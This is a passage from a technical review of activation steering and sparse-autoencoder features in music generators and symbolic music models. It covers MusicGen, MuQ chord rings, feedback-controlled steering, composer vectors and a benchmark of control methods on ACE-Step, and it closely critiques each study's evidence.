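Here $W_{d,j}$ is the column for feature $j$, and $\beta$ is the feature's highest activation in its example clips. They set the strength $\alpha$ to 1, so steering added as much of the feature as its strongest example clip contains. The prompt was always "Simple melody". They counted steering as an improvement if the steered clip had a higher CLAP similarity to the feature's ten example clips than the unsteered clip did.

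Steering led to an improvement for 268 of the 1,071 features tested, or 25%. The rate ranged from 15.3% for one SAE at layer 46 to 35.1% for one at layer 36. Steering in a random direction should bring the clip closer to the examples about half the time, so a rate of 25% suggests that steering at full strength often made the music less like the examples, perhaps by damaging it. Weaker steering might have worked for more features. Singh and colleagues present the experiment only as evidence that steerable features exist.

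They also ran a listening test with ten people and 100 trials. In each trial, listeners heard an example of the target feature and three candidate clips: one unsteered, one steered with the feature, and one steered along a random direction of the same length. They matched the feature-steered clip to the target 66 times and each of the others 17 times. This is good evidence that the best features have an audible effect and that the effect depends on their direction.

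The trials used only the 50 most steerable features, so the 66% does not apply to a typical feature. Choosing these features may also have made the comparison with random directions too easy. Among 1,071 steered clips, a few dozen will resemble their targets partly by luck, and if listeners heard the same clips that CLAP had ranked highest, the feature-steered clips benefited from that luck. A stricter control would steer along 1,071 random directions and use the 50 clips that came closest to their targets.

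### What an unsteerable feature means

A feature that fails to steer a model may still represent something real. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that detect a pattern in a language model's input from features that affect its output. One feature in Gemma 2 activates on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying another feature made the model write fluently about hair, although the words that activated it had nothing to do with hair. Few features were good at both detecting input patterns and affecting the output. When Arad and colleagues discarded features with little effect on the output, SAE steering improved two- to threefold on the AxBench benchmark, where it had previously done worse than difference of means.

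The same distinction could explain many of the failures in MusicGen. Singh and colleagues chose each feature's examples from recordings they fed into the model, so the examples show what the feature detects. A harpsichord feature may help MusicGen detect a harpsichord that is already playing but be unable to make the model introduce one.

The best layers for steering seem to differ between the two kinds of model, however. In Gemma 2, the features that affect the output are mostly in the last third of the layers, whereas in MusicGen the last layer tested steered worst. This may be because features near the end of a model can only raise the probability of particular tokens. In a language model, a single token such as "hair" can express a concept, but a MusicGen codec token covers 20 milliseconds of sound, which is too short to convey a genre such as hardstyle techno.

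A concept may also be spread over several features, so that no single feature can produce it. Staniszewski and colleagues trained SAEs on layers 7 and 8 of ACE-Step and steered with sums of features. They used contrasting prompts to choose features that were active for a concept and rarely active for its opposite, so this part of the method needed labels. The best combination for piano was 5 features from layer 7 and 20 from layer 8, while violin needed 20 and 50. The number of features mattered a lot for piano and vocal gender but little for tempo and mood.

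*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, in language models, picking the features most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it, and that related features sharing the concept can be about as effective. Testing one feature at a time, as in the MusicGen study, would miss any concept that requires a group of features.

SAE steering can work in audio when researchers choose suitable features. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) raised the probability of laughter in generated speech from 0.02 to 0.79. But laughter is a distinct sound that a synthetic voice can add without changing its sentence, whereas adding taiko drums to a "simple melody" conflicts with the prompt and requires the model to arrange the rest of the music around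 them.

### Following pitch, timbre and loudness through generation

Researchers can measure the sound and learn which features predict the measurements, instead of guessing what each feature means. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) does this for audio codecs, so its SAEs describe a generator's output format, not the activations inside it.

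Paek and colleagues trained SAEs on about 31 hours of audio from three codecs: EnCodec, WavTokenizer and the one that Stable Audio Open shares with the song generator DiffRhythm. They then used linear probes to predict pitch, loudness and timbre (measured by spectral centroid) from the SAE features. Pitch had 66 classes, one per semitone, and loudness and timbre had 20 each. Accuracy was 75% to 87% for pitch and 17% to 46% for timbre. For loudness, it was 56% to 63% with EnCodec and 17% to 49% with the other two codecs. The paper doesn't report how accurate the same probes are when applied directly to the codecs' latents, so it is unclear how much the SAE contributes.

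In a chorale clip, adding a probe's weights to the SAE features and decoding the result moved the pitch towards a high C, made the sound brighter or reduced its loudness, while the other properties stayed largely the same. This method edits finished audio, so it doesn't show that the same directions would steer a generator.

Paek and colleagues also used the probes to follow DiffRhythm as it turned noise into 95-second clips over 32 steps. For each of 500 prompts, they averaged each probe's predictions over the clip at every step and measured how far the average had moved from its value for pure noise towards its final value. Pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by timbre and then loudness. They conclude that the model establishes pitch before it refines texture and dynamics.

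The order is plausible but could be partly an artifact of the probes. They were trained on clean audio, and the loudness and timbre probes were much less accurate than the pitch probe, so those two may give stable predictions only once the audio is cleaner. Because of the averaging, "pitch" here means the overall mix of notes in 95 seconds, which could settle while the melody was still changing.

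### Groups of features linked by transposition

Separate features are an awkward way to describe harmony, because a C major chord and a C♯ major chord have the same structure at different pitches. In *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, Lin and Xia (2026) look for groups of features that are transpositions of one another in MuQ and MusicFM, two models that analyse music but don't generate it.

The method trains several SAEs together, each on the same music shifted by a different number of semitones. For every moment in the music, all the SAEs must use the same $k$ feature numbers. With two SAEs, A for the original music and B for the version one semitone higher, it works like this:

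1. Suppose feature 5 in A responds to C major chords. Because A and B must use the same feature numbers, feature 5 in B tends to respond to the same moments, where the chord is now C♯ major.
2. The method searches A for the feature whose direction is closest to that of B's feature 5. If this is feature 812, then feature 812 in A should represent C♯ major.
3. It repeats the process from feature 812 to find D major, and so on. After twelve steps, the chain should return to feature 5.

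The result is a ring of twelve features. A researcher who identifies one as C major can label the other eleven by counting around the ring.

Lin and Xia trained on 326 synthesised songs without vocals and found rings for major and minor chords in both models. On a set of Chinese pop recordings, the MuQ rings identified the root correctly 85.3% of the time when given the chord boundaries. A specialised chord-recognition system, which had to find the boundaries itself, scored 84.3%. The rings scored 80.0% when the boundaries came from the SAE features.

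MuQ also had an unexpected ring of features, each of which responds to a particular chord only when that chord is the subdominant, the chord on the fourth note of the scale. In B♭ major, for example, the E♭ feature is active during E♭ chords. In minor keys, the features usually respond to the subdominant of the relative major. The active feature therefore indicates the key, and it identified keys slightly more accurately than a probe trained on labelled data (56.9% against 54.7% on the largest test set, counting relative keys as the same).

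They found no such ring for the tonic, the home chord, although a linear probe could detect it. They propose that MuQ has no explicit tonic feature and that the probe computes it from other information, such as the chords. A simple set of rules for inferring the key from the chord features worked well, which supports this explanation. But SAEs can miss features that exist, so the absence of a tonic ring is only weak evidence that MuQ does not represent the tonic.

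The training method encourages rings because it links the SAEs by steps of one semitone, but it probably did not create the underlying features. An ordinary SAE trained without pitch-shifted music also contained subdominant features that identified keys almost as well (56.6%), although Lin and Xia needed a trained probe to find them.

Nobody has yet used such rings to steer a music generator. They might help with chord quality and scales, which MusicRFM could barely control with one vector per attribute. A ring provides a separate direction for each root instead of a single "major" direction.

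### Found in the model or made by the settings

If features are part of a model, SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this on language models by changing only the random initialization of the SAEs. In the largest model, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. Overlap fell as the number of features or $k$ increased, and top-k SAEs overlapped less than an older type. The SAE that supplied half of the MusicGen features is a top-k SAE with the larger number of features and the larger $k$.

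SAE features in audio models also differ between training runs, especially in early layers. Aparin and colleagues compared two SAEs per layer and counted a feature as shared if it was active on largely the same data as a feature in the other SAE. In HuBERT, 7% of the features were shared at layer 1, 70% at layer 10 and 51% at layer 12. If the same is true of MusicGen, many of its 2,344 layer-2 features would not reappear in a second run. Singh and colleagues don't report a test with different random starts, but distorted rock and a few other concepts recur across their SAEs with different settings, which suggests that some features are robust.

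An unstable feature can still be meaningful. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and these accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations. The features that hardly ever reappeared had little effect individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. In the harpsichord example, one SAE might use (1, 0) and (0, 1) while another uses (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both pairs describe the same plane, even though they have no features in common. This is another reason to steer with groups of features, and to expect the rings in MuQ to be more reproducible than their individual members. Lin and Xia found all three rings again with four random starts, although they had to relax their matching rule because some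 rings were incomplete.

A more serious challenge is that features can get convincing labels even when their directions are largely arbitrary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of an SAE at or near random values and trained the rest on language-model activations. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on making targeted changes to the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

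In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the top-k type recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common features. An SAE trained on a music model's activations could likewise miss a rare rhythm or scale that the model represents well.

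Neither Singh and colleagues nor Lin and Xia compare their SAEs with partly random ones. Without that comparison, the labels are weak evidence that the MusicGen features belong to the model, so the listening test, which has a random-direction control, matters more. The chord rings in MuQ are stronger evidence, because an arbitrary set of features would be unlikely to follow all twelve transpositions in order and to identify chords in recordings outside the training data.

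## Steering models that write notes rather than audio

Many doubts about steering in audio come from the beat trackers, probes and audio-text models that researchers use to measure it. Symbolic models avoid much of this problem because they output each note's pitch and duration as numbers, which researchers can average directly.

The averages are exact but crude, because different musical changes can affect them in the same way. For example, average pitch rises if the melodies get higher, but also if the model stops including a double bass part.

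### Moving pitch and duration

In May 2026, Prokopiou and colleagues tested difference-of-means steering on the Multitrack Music Transformer, which writes one orchestral note per step. They took passages from the top and bottom fifths of the training music for pitch and for duration. Low-pitched passages averaged 60 or less on the MIDI scale, where middle C is 60 and each semitone adds 1, and high-pitched ones averaged at least 67.6. The limits for duration were 6.5 and 14.5 ticks, with 12 ticks to a beat. For each layer, they computed a vector from the activations at the last event of each passage, using 1,280 passages from each fifth, and added it to that layer during generation.

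The table shows the results at a strength of 2, when the model started from nothing.

| Steering toward | Average without steering | Average with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Low pitch | 65.7 | 36.7 |
| High pitch | 65.7 | 81.2 |
| Short notes | 7.5 ticks | 3.1 ticks |
| Long notes | 7.5 ticks | 38.1 ticks |

These are very large shifts. Steering down lowered the average pitch by 29 semitones, to about the lowest note of a cello. According to Dong and colleagues, the model picks a note's pitch and instrument independently and cannot rule out unsuitable combinations. Steering this far could therefore give a flute notes it can't play, and the study's quality measures would not detect the problem.

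Prokopiou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between steering strength and pitch, which they take as support for the linear representation hypothesis. Their p-value of 0.0009 matches a correlation over nine points, so they probably correlated the average pitch at each of nine strengths rather than the pitch of individual pieces. Pitch also levels off at high strengths. *Closing the Loop*, a June follow-up by Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026), found that raising the strength from 1 to 2 in a close variant of the method lowered the average pitch from 82.1 to 78.4.

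In a harder test, *Closing the Loop* gave the model 16 beats of unusually low or high music and steered the continuation in the opposite direction. Upward steering succeeded in 96.1% of cases and downward steering in 85.6%, and pitch moved by 31.7 semitones on average. Some of the upward continuations would probably have succeeded without steering, because the paper counts any move away from the opening as a success, and pitch rose from 49.4 to 57.7 in unsteered continuations of low openings. After high openings, unsteered pitch stayed at about 81. The upward drift is too small to explain the average shift, but it could explain why upward steering failed less often.

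Both studies number the model's layers from 0 to 11 because they count the attention and feed-forward parts of each of its six blocks as separate layers. Long and short passages were easiest to tell apart at layer 2, and high-pitched and low-pitched ones at layer 11. Prokopiou and colleagues infer that the model encodes rhythm earlier than melody. However, steering duration worked best at layers 8 to 11, so the best layer for reading an attribute was again a poor predictor of where to steer it.

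The follow-up compared groups of layers, using a score that averages shifts in pitch and duration. Steering the last four layers scored 41.3, about the same as steering all 12 (39.4), while steering the first four scored 9.7. Steering all 12 damaged the music least. In MusicGen, giving each layer its own vector had worked less well than using one vector everywhere. The Multitrack Music Transformer has a quarter as many layers by this count, so differences from the early layers accumulate less.

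### Separating pitch from duration

High notes in the training music tend to be short, so the vectors for pitch and duration overlap. Their cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, averaged 0.49 and peaked at 0.81 in layer 3, where 0 would mean perpendicular and 1 parallel. To reduce the interference, Prokopiou and colleagues used Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, which removes from the duration vector $v_d$ whatever lies along the pitch vector $v_p$:

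$$v_d^{\perp} = v_d - \frac{v_d \cdot v_p}{\lVert v_p\rVert^2}\, v_p$$

Suppose $v_p$ is (2, 0) and $v_d$ is (−1, 2), so that steering toward longer notes also lowers the pitch. Adding the two gives (1, 2), which has only half of the original push toward high pitch. The dot product is −2 and the squared length of $v_p$ is 4, so the formula subtracts −0.5 × (2, 0) from $v_d$ and leaves (0, 2). Adding this to $v_p$ gives (2, 2), which keeps the full push.

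Orthogonalisation helps only when the two goals conflict. When steering towards high, short notes, the original vectors reinforce each other, since (2, 0) − (−1, 2) = (3, −2), and the formula would remove that reinforcement.

In a test on 1,600 pieces, both attributes moved as intended in 88.5% of cases with this method and 85.2% with simple addition. If each method was tested on a quarter of the pieces, a gap this small could easily be due to chance. The other two ways of orthogonalising did worse than simple addition. Adjusting the pitch vector instead of the duration vector gave 82.7%, and adjusting both equally gave 79.3%.

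Perpendicular vectors don't guarantee independent effects. Steering toward longer notes may still lower the pitch once the rest of the network processes the change, because long notes and low notes went together in the training music. A direct test would steer duration alone with the adjusted vector and check whether the pitch stays the same. The study's success rates measure only how often both attributes moved in the intended direction.

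### When weak steering disappears

An SAE's separate features offer another way to keep attributes apart. *Closing the Loop* uses an SAE at layer 10 with 4,096 features, at most 128 of which can be active at once. The method adds a multiple $\lambda$ of a steering vector to the feature scores, reapplies the top-k rule, and decodes the result.

The second top-k step can erase weak steering. Suppose only two features can be active, the scores are (5, 3, 0), and the steering vector is (0, 0, 4). At a strength of 0.5, the scores become (5, 3, 2), and the top-k step removes the third feature, leaving (5, 3, 0), as if there had been no steering. At a strength of 1, the scores become (5, 3, 4), which the top-k step reduces to (5, 0, 4). The third feature jumps from 0 to 4 and the second drops to 0, so an attribute that should increase gradually appears suddenly.

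In Prokopiou and colleagues' experiments, a fixed steering strength of 0.5 lengthened notes from about 8 ticks to 12.3, although they state that steering has no effect below a strength of 1. When they searched at each step for the smallest strength that would get at least one target feature past the cut-off, that strength averaged 0.01. Different features evidently pass at different strengths. The vector also lowers the scores of opposing features, which can change the output even if no new feature becomes active.

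### A controller that adjusts the strength

Their solution comes from control engineering. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) showed that common steering methods for language models act like a *proportional* controller, which pushes in proportion to the current error. Such a controller never quite reaches its target if something keeps pushing back. A heater that worked this way would always leave a room slightly cold in winter, because it would produce no heat at exactly the right temperature.

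Nguyen and colleagues added two terms to correct this and applied the controller from one layer to the next. *Closing the Loop* also applies it from one generation step to the next. At each step, it measures the average activity of the 32 features with the largest weights in the steering vector. The error $e(t)$ is the target activity minus this average, and the steering strength is

$$\lambda(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i\, I(t-1) + K_d\,\bigl(e(t) - e(t-1)\bigr),$$

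where $I$ is the running total of past errors. The first term responds to the current error. The second, the *integral* term, grows for as long as the error persists. The third, the *derivative* term, becomes negative when the error is falling, which reduces overshooting.

The following example uses invented numbers. The target is 1, features pass the cut-off at a strength of 0.8, and the three constants are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The error is 1 before the first step, and the running total starts at 0.

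| Step | Feature activity | Error | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.04 | 0.86 |

With the proportional term alone, the strength would stay at 0.50 and the features would never pass the cut-off. The accumulated error raises the strength enough for them to pass at step 3. The error then falls, and the strength levels off.

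The real controller raises its target smoothly from 0 to 2 over the first 64 steps. SMITIN also adjusts its steering strength during generation, but it uses trained probes and simple percentage rules.

The integral term used by Prokopiou and colleagues seems to have acted mostly as a constant boost to strength. They limit the running total to 10 and use $K_i = 0.05$ for pitch, so the term can add at most 0.5. Including it raised the average strength from 0.66 to 1.14, nearly the full 0.5. These figures cast doubt on their claim that the term is essential for passing the cut-off.

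The features also don't seem to have been blocked without it. Since $K_p$ is 1, an average strength of 0.66 under proportional control implies an average error of about 0.66. If the cut-off had kept the features inactive, the error would have stayed close to the target of 2.

### Feedback compared with a fixed strength

The main comparison uses 40 pieces per condition and a fixed strength of 3. The last two rows give the Fréchet music distance from the training music.

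| Measure | No steering | Fixed strength | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering toward high pitch | 68.8 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| Steering toward low pitch | 67.9 | 44.9 | 44.0 |
| Steering toward long notes (ticks) | 8.0 | 22.2 | 18.9 |
| Steering toward short notes (ticks) | 7.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Distance, pitch steering | 381.5 | 487.7 | 461.9 |
| Distance, duration steering | 385.3 | 525.9 | 501.2 |

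Feedback moved pitch as far as fixed steering did, using an average strength of only 1.15 when raising it. For both attributes, the distance was about 5% lower with feedback than with fixed steering. For pitch, that reduction is about a quarter of the increase in distance that fixed steering caused.

It is unclear whether feedback explains the controller's results, because a fixed strength near 1 might do as well. Prokopiou and colleagues tested this only for long notes, where a fixed strength of 1 lengthened notes more than the controller did (21.2 ticks against 18.9) and kept more of them in one scale (91.3% against 84.7%).

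The distance is also too noisy to support a difference of 5%. *Frechet Music Distance* (Retkowski, Stępniak and Modrzejewski, 2024) introduced the measure, which uses a trained model to turn each piece into a vector and then compares two collections of vectors, so judging quality again depends on a trained model. They found that small samples inflate the distance. A random 1,000 pieces from a collection of 1,276 scored 0.28 against the whole collection, but a random 100 scored 11.14. With 40 pieces per condition, the unsteered model's distance ranged from 381.5 to 417.6 across the tables in *Closing the Loop*, a wider spread than the 26-point gain from feedback on pitch.

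The study's other quality measure adds up how far a piece departs from the training music in pitch variety, fit to a scale and rhythmic regularity. It doesn't penalise music for being too regular or fitting a scale too well. A piece that repeated one note in a steady rhythm would score 2.97, slightly better than the unsteered music in the duration experiment, which scored 3.05.

The evidence that feedback makes transitions smoother is stronger. With feedback, feature activity changed by at most 0.022 per step, whereas with a fixed vector of gradually increasing strength, the features stayed at zero and then switched on in one jump. The paper has no listening test, so it doesn't show whether anyone would hear the difference.

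The controller can also steer the music away from its opening and back again. After very high openings, it lowered the average pitch to 44.5 and then raised it to 67.8. When steering was turned off after the drop instead, the average recovered only to 59.0. Reversing the sign of a fixed vector might also work, but the study did not test this.

### Composers as directions

Style is much harder to measure than pitch. In the 2025 workshop paper *Composer Vector*, Jiang and Xu steered NotaGen and ChatMusician, two models that write ABC notation, toward the styles of 11 composers. An April 2026 version by Jiang, Yao and colleagues reports the same main results.

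To build a composer's vector, they joined a prompt naming the composer to each of the composer's scores, saved the last token's activation, and averaged these activations. They used a late layer where composers were easy to tell apart. During generation, they added a multiple of the vector to the activation and rescaled the result to the activation's original length. They did not steer at bar lines or other formatting tokens.

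Each composer vector is an average activation, whereas most steering vectors are differences. If the average activation is (10, 2) for Bach and (10, −2) for Chopin, a difference of means toward Bach would be (0, 4), but the composer vector for Bach is (10, 2), most of which is common to both composers. Some vectors are also based on very little music, since the source collection contains only two scores by Debussy and four by Ravel.

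Jiang and colleagues measured success with a classifier that estimates the probability that each of the 11 composers wrote a piece. When NotaGen was prompted for Debussy, adding the Beethoven vector raised Beethoven's probability from 33.7% to 52.2%. The paper's text reports increases for 97.5% of prompt-and-vector combinations in NotaGen and 84.3% in ChatMusician, but its full tables show increases for 106 of 121 (88%) and 92 of 121 (76%). In one of the exceptions, when ChatMusician was prompted for Haydn, adding the Bach vector lowered Bach's probability from 63.6% to 36.7%.

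Stronger steering generally raised the target's probability. When the prompt named Bach, Mozart or Beethoven, Rachmaninoff's probability more than doubled as steering strength rose from 0.1 to 0.8.

Blending two composers' styles uses a weighted sum of their vectors. As the weight shifted from Mozart to Debussy, Debussy's probability rose and Mozart's fell, but the trends were weak for the two pairs that included Rachmaninoff. High probabilities for two composers in different pieces don't show that any single piece combines their styles.

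To remove a style, the method subtracts the composer's vector. Both versions of the paper describe this, but neither reports results for it. Because the vector is an average, subtracting it would also remove what all the composers have in common, so a difference vector seems a better choice.

### Whether the classifier measures style

The classifier identified the right composer for 89.4% of real pieces, but it rarely recognised the models' imitations. For music that NotaGen generated from a Haydn prompt, it gave Haydn a probability of only 1.6%, below the 9.1% that an even split among 11 composers would give. Adding the Haydn vector raised Haydn's probability to 4.0%. Either NotaGen imitates Haydn badly or the classifier relies on cues that the generated scores lack.

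In *Style-based Composer Identification and Attribution of Symbolic Music Scores*, Simonetta (2025) reviewed 58 papers on such classifiers and warned that they may detect period, genre or nationality instead of individual style. The 11 composers here range from Bach to Ravel, so detecting period alone would help a classifier a lot. Telling contemporaries apart is a stricter test. In the well-evaluated studies Simonetta lists for one set of 107 pieces by Haydn and Mozart, accuracy was 79% to 89%, with only two composers to choose from.

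Jiang and colleagues also found that steering made the music more similar to what the models write when prompted for the target composer. One of their two similarity measures uses the same CLaMP 3 model as the classifier, so that measure and the classifier could share biases. The results are reasonable evidence that the vectors change the music in composer-related ways, but listeners or music scholars would have to judge whether the music sounds like Beethoven.

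### What carries over to audio

The pitch and duration results show that steering can change a directly measured property of the music, not just the score from a trained judge. That makes the tempo results in MusicGen more believable, but the findings about layers are unlikely to transfer. The last layers of the Multitrack Music Transformer feed almost directly into a score for every possible pitch, so adding a vector there is close to raising the scores of all high notes, which can be done without changing the activations. Neither study compares steering with this simpler method. In contrast, MusicGen has no token for "high note" or "fast", so steering has to influence many 20-millisecond frames together.

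The cut-off problem affects audio models only if the method reapplies the top-k rule after steering. Singh and colleagues avoided it in MusicGen by adding a feature's direction directly to the residual stream.

Feedback could be more useful in audio models than in these experiments, because the same steering strength may change the tempo of different pieces by different amounts. A controller could in principle adjust the strength until the music reached a target tempo, such as 120 beats per minute. But it would need several seconds of sound and a reliable beat tracker to measure its error, whereas the pitch of a symbolic model's note is known as soon as the model writes it.

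## How activation steering compares with other controls, and how control is measured

Someone who wants a little more piano in a generated song can steer the model's activations, change the prompt, change the vectors that encode the prompt, or train a small addition to the model's weights. Most steering studies leave out nearly all of the alternatives to steering. Staniszewski and colleagues compared eight methods on ACE-Step, using each to change nine attributes of the same 100 thirty-second tracks.

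### Prompts, embeddings and sliders

The attributes were piano, violin, mood, tempo, vocal gender, guitar type (acoustic or electric), vocal style (rapped or sung) and two genre pairs (jazz or rock, and classical or electronic). Each method ran at 15 strengths in each direction.

In *prompt switching*, generation starts with the original prompt and finishes with one that also includes the attribute. ACE-Step took 30 denoising steps, so using the second prompt for the last 25 changes the music more than using it for the last 5. Two other methods keep the words of the prompt but change its encoding. Both add a difference between the encodings of two contrasting prompts, one to the whole encoded prompt and the other only at a single word, such as "song".

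*Concept Sliders*, which Gandikota and colleagues introduced for image generators in 2024, change the weights instead. The method adds a small set of weights to the attention layers and trains them until the model, given only the original prompt, makes the prediction

$$\epsilon(\text{original}) + \eta\,\bigl[\epsilon(\text{fast}) - \epsilon(\text{slow})\bigr].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the unmodified model's prediction for a prompt at one denoising step, and $\eta$ sets how far training shifts the prediction. Multiplying the added weights by a larger or smaller number then makes the music faster or slower.

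*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) needs no training. It runs the model on all three prompts at every step and combines the predictions with the same formula. Generation took 9.5 seconds instead of 6.5, but a Concept Slider first needs 22 minutes of training. On ten audio attributes in Stable Audio Open, FreeSliders scored 2.58 overall and Concept Sliders 2.20 when an automatic procedure chose the strengths for each attribute. With default strengths, the scores were almost equal, at 1.83 and 1.82. A fair comparison therefore has to match the methods' strengths in some way.

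### Scoring a trade-off as an area

Any method can add piano if it is free to change the rest of the song. Staniszewski and colleagues therefore capped each method's strength at the point where it altered the track as much as full prompt switching did, as measured by LPAPS. Within that limit, they scored each method by the area under the alignment-preservation curve, as they had when comparing sets of layers:

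$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^{P_{\max}} \Delta a(p)\, dp$$

Here $\Delta a$ is the gain in similarity to a description such as "a piano song", and preservation $p$ is the maximum LPAPS distance minus the distance at the current strength. The two methods in the table are invented.

| Strength | Distance from original | Preservation | Gain, method A | Gain, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
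| Half | 2 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Full | 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives method A an area of 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.10 and method B an area of 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. Both add the same amount of piano at full strength, but A adds most of it while the song is still close to the original.

The next table gives the real scores. The last two columns split the MuQ score by direction, averaged over the nine attributes. "Toward" means toward piano, violin, acoustic guitar, happy, fast, female, rapped, jazz or classical, and "away" means the opposite.

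| Method | MuQ | CLAP | MuQ, toward | MuQ, away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, functional layers | 0.118 | 0.070 | 0.161 | 0.076 |
| Difference of means, functional layers | 0.104 | 0.065 | 0.142 | 0.067 |
| AUSteer, functional layers | 0.096 | 0.063 | 0.123 | 0.069 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.086 | 0.067 | 0.114 | 0.058 |
| Prompt switching | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.142 | 0.026 |
| AUSteer, all layers | 0.081 | 0.058 | 0.107 | 0.055 |
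| FreeSliders | 0.079 | 0.049 | 0.103 | 0.054 |
| Difference of means, all layers | 0.075 | 0.046 | 0.101 | 0.049 |
| Encoding changed at one word | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.053 | 0.017 |
| Encoding changed throughout | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

The three highest-scoring methods under MuQ all steer the functional layers, which the patching experiment had identified. Under CLAP, the SAE leads Concept Sliders by only 0.003. The standard errors are large (0.019 for the SAE and 0.010 for Concept Sliders under MuQ), but much of that spread comes from some attributes being far easier to change than others. Comparing the methods one attribute at a time avoids this problem. The SAE beats Concept Sliders on seven of the nine attributes under MuQ and six under CLAP. Difference of means does better in the functional layers than in all layers on all nine attributes under MuQ and eight under CLAP, so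 the evidence for restricting the layers is stronger than the evidence for ranking the SAE first.

Prompt switching adds an attribute well, but it falls behind overall because it is poor at moving the music in the opposite direction. When adding the attribute, it ties with difference of means in the functional layers at 0.142, and it beats every other method for jazz and classical music.

That weakness is partly due to the scoring. Staniszewski and colleagues used one description per attribute, so steering toward a male voice counts as a success if the clip becomes less similar to "female vocal singing", even if it contains no singing at all. The "away" scores are evidence that activation steering can suppress an attribute, but weaker evidence that it can introduce the opposite one.

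Activation steering in the functional layers also changes the music more evenly as the strength rises than prompt switching, which tends to produce abrupt jumps. The benchmark measures evenness by normalising the alignment gains to between 0 and 1 and taking the standard deviation of the steps between them. Under MuQ, the standard deviation was 0.054 to 0.063 for the three activation steering methods and 0.185 for prompt switching. Concept Sliders and FreeSliders were about as even as activation steering, at 0.056 and 0.055.

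### Why restricting the layers harms weight sliders

Restricting difference-of-means steering to layers 7 and 8 of ACE-Step raised its score by 39% under MuQ and 40% under CLAP. The same restriction lowered the score of Concept Sliders by 21% under MuQ and 25% under CLAP. A difference-of-means vector uses whatever the model already does at a layer. In a layer that has little control over piano, the vector adds side effects without much piano, so leaving that layer out helps.

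Concept Sliders work differently because training can build new mechanisms anywhere in the network, and Staniszewski and colleagues give this as the reason for the loss. The training objective depends only on the final prediction, so training can distribute the change across the added weights in 24 layers in any way that produces that prediction. Confining the change to two layers leaves far fewer weights to train, and the layers where the original model takes in the prompt need not be the best places to add them.

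The prompt-based methods provide a check on the patching results. When restricted to layers 7 and 8, prompt switching kept 81% of its MuQ score and FreeSliders kept all of its score. Both methods tested the two layers together, and their results roughly agree with the sum of the layers' separate impacts in patching (0.78), although area under the curve and impact are different quantities.

### What listeners heard

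Staniszewski and colleagues also collected 1,279 ratings of steering for piano, vocal gender and tempo from 32 listeners. In each trial, a listener heard seven steered versions of the same piece and could drag a slider to change the steering strength while the music played. Listeners rated from 1 to 5 how seamlessly the attribute appeared, how good the audio sounded and how smooth the transition was.

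The seamlessness ratings support steering only the functional layers. Listeners rated difference of means in those layers above the all-layer version 47% of the time, below it 15% of the time, and equal to it otherwise. The functional-layer version had the highest average seamlessness rating of any method, at 3.32, followed by AUSteer in the same layers at 3.24 and the SAE at 3.22. Differences in audio quality and smoothness were smaller.

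The study left out Concept Sliders, so it cannot settle the closest comparison in the benchmark. It also relied heavily on a few listeners. Only seven finished all 15 trials, and they could account for as many as 735 of the ratings. Repeated ratings from one person reflect the same taste, so they do not make up for having few listeners.

Musical experience made a large difference. The table gives average seamlessness ratings for methods restricted to the functional layers.

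| Method | Less experienced (18 listeners) | More experienced (14 listeners) |
|---|---|---|
| FreeSliders | 3.38 | 2.71 |
| SAE | 3.27 | 3.17 |
| Difference of means | 3.23 | 3.40 |
| Prompt switching | 3.20 | 2.80 |
| AUSteer | 3.10 | 3.42 |

Less experienced listeners gave FreeSliders the highest rating, so activation steering's overall lead comes from the more experienced listeners. Staniszewski and colleagues suggest that experienced listeners notice more of the artifacts that prompt and score methods introduce. That is plausible, but with 14 people the difference could also be chance. The listening tests for MusicRFM and for steering with MusicGen's SAE features were even smaller.

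### Two or three attributes at once

Staniszewski and colleagues changed several attributes at once by adding their steering vectors together, reversing a vector's sign to reduce that attribute. They tried five pairs and four triples. For all nine combinations, difference of means did better on both MuQ and CLAP when applied to the functional layers than when applied to all layers. The SAE had the highest MuQ score for five of the nine.

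Steering is weaker when two attributes are combined. The SAE scored 0.196 for piano alone and 0.181 for violin alone, but the two averaged 0.114 when steered together. For piano and female vocals, the average fell from 0.120 when steered separately to 0.027 when steered together. Some loss is expected because the track was allowed to change about as much for two attributes as for one. The combined score averages over the attributes, so it could hide a clip that gained a piano but no singer.

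### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

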